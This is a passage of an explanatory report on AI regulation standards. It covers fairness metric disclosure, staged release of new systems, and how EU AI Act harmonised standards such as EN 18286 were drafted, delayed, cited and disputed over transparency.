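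The reply is a good argument against one number for all AI, but not against a number for triage models or CV-screening tools. It also does not justify keeping the provider's choice secret. A standard could require every provider of a screening tool to publish its results on all four fairness definitions, even if it set a tolerance for only one. This would take little extra work, because all four results are calculated from the same counts. The maker of the tool in the example could still defend its choice of equal opportunity, but it would also have to publish the figures of 45 and 24.

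For some new systems, nobody will know enough at first to set a sensible passing score. Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing these systems in stages, with safeguards and monitoring as the number of users grows. A hospital might run a new triage model for three months without showing its results to the nurses, then compare its decisions with theirs. It would have to decide beforehand how many missed patients would end the trial.

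## What happened when the European Union tied a law to AI standards?

The EU AI Act lets providers use standards to show that a high-risk AI system is lawful, but none of those standards existed when the Act entered into force in August 2024. JTC 21, the committee writing them, missed two deadlines. In July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because of this delay. The first of the standards, EN 18286, gained legal effect in October 2026. It covers how a provider manages its work and leaves accuracy and other properties of the AI system to later standards.

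### How a standard gains legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly stated "essential requirements", the results that a product must achieve, and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026:

1. The law states a requirement, such as "an appropriate level of accuracy".
2. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the three recognised European standards bodies, which can accept or decline it.
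3. Experts write the standard. For the AI Act they do this in JTC 21, which CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend the meetings and advise on the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
4. The Commission assesses the finished text against the law and the request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard then gives a presumption of conformity.

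The presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, as the European Commission describes it in its online questions and answers. Suppose the Commission cites a standard on accuracy and the maker of the triage model follows it. A regulator who thinks the model is too inaccurate then has to show that it breaks the law. If the maker had used its own method, it would have had to make the case for that method.

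The presumption applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Each harmonised standard therefore has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. A maker that followed a standard on logging, for example, would not be presumed to meet the Act's requirements on accuracy.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but some manufacturers will need an outside assessment if they don't apply them. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid this assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that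 it had no plans at that stage to write any for the AI Act, but might publish guidance to fill the gaps.

A standard can later lose its citation. The European Parliament or a member state can object that the standard does not fully satisfy the law, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission's current request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten subjects. *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by JTC 21's secretariat that the Council of the EU circulated, names the main standards the committee is writing in response. One of them, the AI trustworthiness framework, apparently covers the five subjects that have no separate standard.

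| Subject | Article of the Act | JTC 21's work | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft, 2026 |
| Quality and governance of data | 10 | Standards on datasets and on bias (prEN 18283) | Bias draft dated November 2026 |
| Record keeping through logs | 12 | AI trustworthiness framework | Unpublished in July 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | AI trustworthiness framework | Unpublished in July 2026 |
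| Human oversight | 14 | AI trustworthiness framework | Unpublished in July 2026 |
| Accuracy | 15 | AI trustworthiness framework, with a separate standard on computer vision | Unpublished in July 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | AI trustworthiness framework | Unpublished in July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Cybersecurity standard | Unpublished in July 2026 |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
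| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework | Unpublished in July 2026 |

The request requires more than good management. Where applicable, the standards must include test procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria". For accuracy, they must require providers to choose, declare and reliably measure their metrics and levels. They must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system, with "suitably defined levels", but only "where justified". JTC 21 could therefore set a pass mark for, say, software that reads X-rays, or decide that none was justified and leave the level to each provider.

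The Commission's checklist for assessing standards is also demanding. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. The joint exercises by national AI institutes showed that reproducible tests are hard to write even for a school mathematics benchmark.

### Two missed deadlines

The Commission made its first request for standards on 22 May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC accepted it, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024, a month after the Act entered into force, they reported significant delays.

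In February 2025, two months before the standards were due, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found basic problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

On 23 June 2025, the Commission replaced the request with a version that reflected the final wording of the Act and set a deadline of 31 August 2025, 69 days away. An enquiry ballot in ISO and IEC lasts 84 days, and JTC 21 did not yet have drafts ready for public consultation. The committee's secretariat seems to have worked to a different date. In a September presentation, it gave the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the request did.

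In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. First, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. Second, if a draft passed its public enquiry, the members could skip the formal vote that normally follows. JTC 21 would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

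The second change saves time but somewhat weakens consensus. Normally, a country can support a draft at the enquiry stage, see how the committee handles its comments, and vote against the result if it is unhappy. Without the formal vote, it has to decide at the enquiry stage whether its objections are serious enough to block the draft. If it votes yes and submits corrections, the text may be published without any of them.

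The small drafting group raises a similar concern, because the most active experts are likely to come from organisations that can afford to send staff to many meetings. CEN-CENELEC responds that the working groups still see each draft and can comment before the enquiry, which is open to everyone, and that the measures are temporary. This is a reasonable defence of the drafting group, but it does not make up for the lost vote.

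### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. Lawmakers adopted the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026, and they entered into force on 27 July. In its recitals, which give the reasons for the law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the heavier than expected compliance burden to late standards and to member states' delays in setting up their authorities and assessment systems. JTC 21 was therefore not solely responsible for the postponement.

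The articles, which appear in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), set new dates for the two groups of high-risk systems:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

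The Act lists emergency patient triage among the Annex III uses, so the maker of the triage model got 16 more months. If the model is also a medical device, it could fall into both groups, so the maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

The postponement also means that more systems may escape the rules, because a system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. A company that sells a system in the summer of 2027 and never significantly redesigns it may therefore avoid duties that would have applied under the original dates. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

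The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply whether or not the standards are ready. Companies can be certain when their duties begin, but not how to meet them. EN 18286 took about a year to go from its enquiry draft to citation. If the bias standard, whose draft is dated November 2026, moves at the same pace, the Commission will cite it only weeks before the rules for hiring tools take effect. Skipping the formal vote could save some of that time. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so standards that take longer would presumably need an extension or a new request.

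The Omnibus also adds work, because the Commission must now request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product safety law together. These are meant to build on harmonised standards already cited under both laws, so a joint standard for AI in medical devices, for example, would have to wait for most of the overdue standards.

### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) includes much of the enquiry draft, dated October 2025. Its main clauses cover these duties:

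- Clause 4, the system as a whole: the provider identifies the laws that apply, decides which of its AI systems to include, and writes a strategy for complying.
- Clauses 5 to 7, management, planning and support: these are close to the clauses with the same numbers in ISO/IEC 42001, but objectives must always be measurable, and clause 6 deals only with risks to the quality system itself.
- Clause 8, making the product: the provider manages the AI system's risks, design, verification, validation, data, environmental sustainability and product documentation.
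- Clause 9, operation: it monitors systems in use, oversees suppliers, controls changes, reports serious incidents and corrects failures to meet requirements.
- Clause 10, evaluation: it reviews the quality system and improves it.

Clauses 8 and 9, which matter most when something goes wrong, take up more than half of these pages. If the triage model missed a stroke after an update and the patient died, the maker would have to report a "serious incident", because the draft's definition includes malfunctions that lead to a death even indirectly. The maker would also have to work out whether the update was a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not planned for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the model's compliance or its intended purpose.

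The draft borrows heavily from older standards. Many of its definitions come from the text that ISO's management system standards share, and others come from ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary, and ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary. Two annexes map its clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. A provider doesn't need a separate quality system for the Act. A maker of medical devices, for example, can add the new requirements to its existing ISO 13485 system.

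The Commission had considered relying on ISO/IEC 42001 alone but decided that it was not sufficient. It found fundamental differences in how the two texts define "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. Under ISO/IEC 42001's broad definition, losing a customer because a model is slow can count as a risk. EN 18286 uses the narrower definition based on harm, where harm includes interference with people's fundamental rights.

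The draft also changes the meaning of "quality". Under ISO 9001, quality includes what customers expect. In the draft of EN 18286, it means meeting regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A hospital might be satisfied with a triage model that shortens its queues, but the model would still lack quality under the draft if it broke the Act's rules on data.

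An annex to the draft describes how to consult people about effects on their rights. The draft's definition of verification also lists consulting affected people, or civil society groups on their behalf, as one way to check measures against risks to those rights. For the triage model, the maker might ask patients who speak little of the local language how nurses had assessed them.

### From enquiry to citation

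CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks regulation. It is not entirely clear whether they used the shortcut. CEN's catalogue lists 11 June 2026 as the "Closure of Vote" at the "Formal Approval" stage, and the published scope is worded differently from the enquiry draft's. Both details suggest that members voted on a revised text.

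The citation took effect on 14 October 2026, about three months after adoption. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the Commission announced it on 19 October. If the remaining standards were finished by the end of 2026 and the Commission again took about three months to assess them, companies would have about eight months to apply them before December 2027.

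Under one criterion on the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause on competence and another on resources. The Commission is unlikely to have applied the criterion literally, since Article 17 itself regulates the provider. But the mismatch shows how unusual the standard is in a system the EU built for products.

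### What EN 18286 does not measure

EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said "changes everything", is very useful to a company that needs to know how to organise its compliance work. It is much less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether a triage model performs well.

The enquiry draft does not specify how accurate an AI system must be. It also has no normative references (other documents that a user must follow to comply), so it does not bring in a metric or test method from elsewhere. The provider sets its own quality objectives. The definition of severity explicitly does not imply a numerical measure.

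For each essential requirement, the provider can choose to show compliance through a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or its own technical solution. In the draft's example, a maker of AI fall detectors relies on a solution it developed after a thorough risk assessment. The maker of the triage model could likewise write its own method for testing sensitivity, and EN 18286 would require it to document that choice. But following EN 18286 would not create a presumption that 90% was an appropriate level if a regulator asked.

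This also limits how much the citation helps manufacturers who want to avoid an outside assessment. They need harmonised standards or common specifications for all the requirements on the system itself, which are in Articles 8 to 15 and so do not include Article 17. The Commission did ask for the quality management standard to help cover technical documentation (Article 11), but the standard would still not cover risk management, data, logs, transparency, oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

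Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products.

### Why were the standards late?

Smith, who writes a newsletter about AI standards, gives three main reasons for the delay: the complexity of the work, the difficulty of reaching consensus, and the lack of established methods for some requirements. He also mentions limited resources and a tight timetable. JTC 21's secretariat gives a similar account and adds that many of the experts who joined were new to drafting standards.

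The short timetable is probably more to blame for the delays than is usually acknowledged. The first request allowed 23 months, whereas ISO and IEC normally allow about 44 months for a project, including its ballots. EN 18286 took just under 38 months from the first request to adoption, so it was late for the AI Act but not slow for a standard. That explanation is becoming less convincing for the bias standard, which was still a draft after 42 months.

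For the first 14 months, the experts also had no final law, which made drafting harder because a standard has to match the wording of the articles it supports. However, the list of ten subjects stayed the same when the Commission replaced the request, and the committee could have made progress on test methods for accuracy or robustness, which depend less on exact legal wording. The late legal text therefore explains some rewriting, but not why JTC 21 was still far from finished a year after the Act was published.

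The order in which the standards are appearing supports the explanation about novelty. The first one published covers quality management, where the committee could borrow from ISO 9001, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO 13485. It had much less to borrow for protecting fundamental rights or defining an appropriate level of accuracy. The Commission requires standards to reflect the "state of the art", which it defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research, but some of these areas have no accepted good practice yet.

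JTC 21's size had mixed effects. Smith calls it one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, with participants from more than 20 countries. More experts can review more drafts, but they also bring more objections, and newcomers need help. The committee had plenty of members but apparently too few who knew AI, European product law and how to write a requirement that someone can check. The decision to give six drafts to a small group of active experts seems to have been a response to this shortage.

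### Cement and radio equipment

Late standards are common in the EU, and Smith's comparisons help to separate these explanations. The revision of EN 197-1, the standard for cement, has taken more than a decade and pushed the industry to look for other approaches. A European standard can therefore stall for years even when its subject is as well understood as cement, so JTC 21's problems might not disappear once researchers agree on how to test AI.

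Radio equipment is a closer parallel for the cost of delay. EU law imposed cybersecurity obligations on some devices before any harmonised standard covered them. Nearly all affected manufacturers had to plan for an expensive assessment by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a government to check products. In 2025, the EU harmonised the EN 18031 standards, which made self-assessment a practical alternative.

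The AI Act would have a similar effect on manufacturers that need a full set of harmonised standards to avoid outside assessment. Providers of most Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, can usually assess themselves even without a standard. Their main problem is that they then have to work out what the Act requires, and regulators may disagree with them. A large company can pay lawyers and engineers to do this work, but a small one may have to delay its product or take the risk.

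### Who writes the standards?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September.

In May 2025, the group had already asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of the working group responsible for risk and quality management. The Commission replied that it did not hold documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes directly. CEN-CENELEC's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

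The Commission disputes that industry dominates the committee. It cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But the public cannot check the results, because they are on a platform that requires a login. It is also unclear whether "independents" include consultants who work for companies, which is one reason the campaigners want consultants to name their clients.

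A headcount of experts would not show how much influence companies have. A company that pays three engineers to attend every meeting may influence a text more than ten academics who attend when they can. Even if companies provide less than half of the experts, a few of their experts could still do much of the drafting.

There is some evidence that other groups have influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and ANEC, a consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. The EU funds these organisations, but not generously for the amount of work involved. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, and these sums have to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. ECOS, an environmental group, receives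 €833,000 but mostly monitors the AI work.

The Commission also argues that industry has to be involved because its engineers know the technology and its companies will use the standards. This is a good argument for including companies but not for keeping their names private. Corporate Europe Observatory wants rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replies that members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. A narrower rule could avoid this by requiring experts only to disclose their employers and clients.

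### Who may read them?

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice shape this dispute. In James Elliott Construction (2016), an Irish building case, the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor how they are made. In Public.Resource.Org (2024), it ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the harmonised standards that two campaign groups had requested.

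The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited. On this view, the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, agendas and minutes. The Commission also argues that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, so it must refuse unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, doubted that the law was so clear. In her April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes or lists of participants. The 2024 ruling therefore leaves open whether the Commission must release them.

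Now that EN 18286 has been cited, it is among the standards the Commission treats as public. People can rely on the 2024 judgment when they ask the Commission for a copy, even though standards bodies still sell the text. But they get access too late to influence what the standard requires.

The Commission points out that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but this safeguard is weaker under the shortcut. Suppose a patients' group first sees the draft on human oversight at the enquiry and finds a serious gap. If the draft passes and the committee skips the formal vote, the group's comment will go into the plans for the next version, while companies use the current one to claim a presumption of conformity. The group's best chance would be to persuade national standards bodies to vote against the draft.

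### The case for closed meetings and paid standards

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and their rules state that working documents should stay within the bodies involved in the work. Participants also agree not to reveal who said what, or whom other participants work for, unless the information is in the official minutes or they have consent. These rules can make compromise easier. An engineer may be more willing to admit that a competitor's test is better if nobody can quote the remark in an advertisement. The rules can also keep outsiders from spending money to prepare for a requirement in an early draft that the committee later drops.

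The argument for selling standards is that the income helps pay for running committees and enquiries. CEN and CENELEC hold the copyright, and their national members sell the texts. If the texts were free, the members would lose that income and might have to charge participants more, which could exclude the small companies and campaign groups that free access is supposed to help.

But the public already pays for some of this work. The Commission has given CEN-CENELEC several grants to develop the AI standards, and experts paid by their employers do much of the drafting. It is also hard to justify charging people to read a text that can determine whether a company or a regulator has to prove its case. Governments could replace the lost sales revenue with a larger grant, though the standards bodies would then depend more on the politicians who set their budgets.

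CEN-CENELEC says it has done more to inform the public about AI standards than it usually does for other standards. JTC 21 has a website, and ETUC coordinates a newsletter that had about 500 subscribers when CEN-CENELEC replied to the inquiry. But the newsletter states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details.

The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Two days later, the Ombudsman published her request that the Commission do more about transparency, using the means it has to encourage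 standards bodies to open up their procedures. She also made a series of suggestions.

The Commission does not have to follow them, and it maintains that the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC are their own affair. But it has some influence, because it writes the requests for standards, pays some of the costs and decides which standards to cite. It could start by asking for a public list of the experts and their employers and clients, which would not reduce sales of standards or reveal what anyone said in a meeting.
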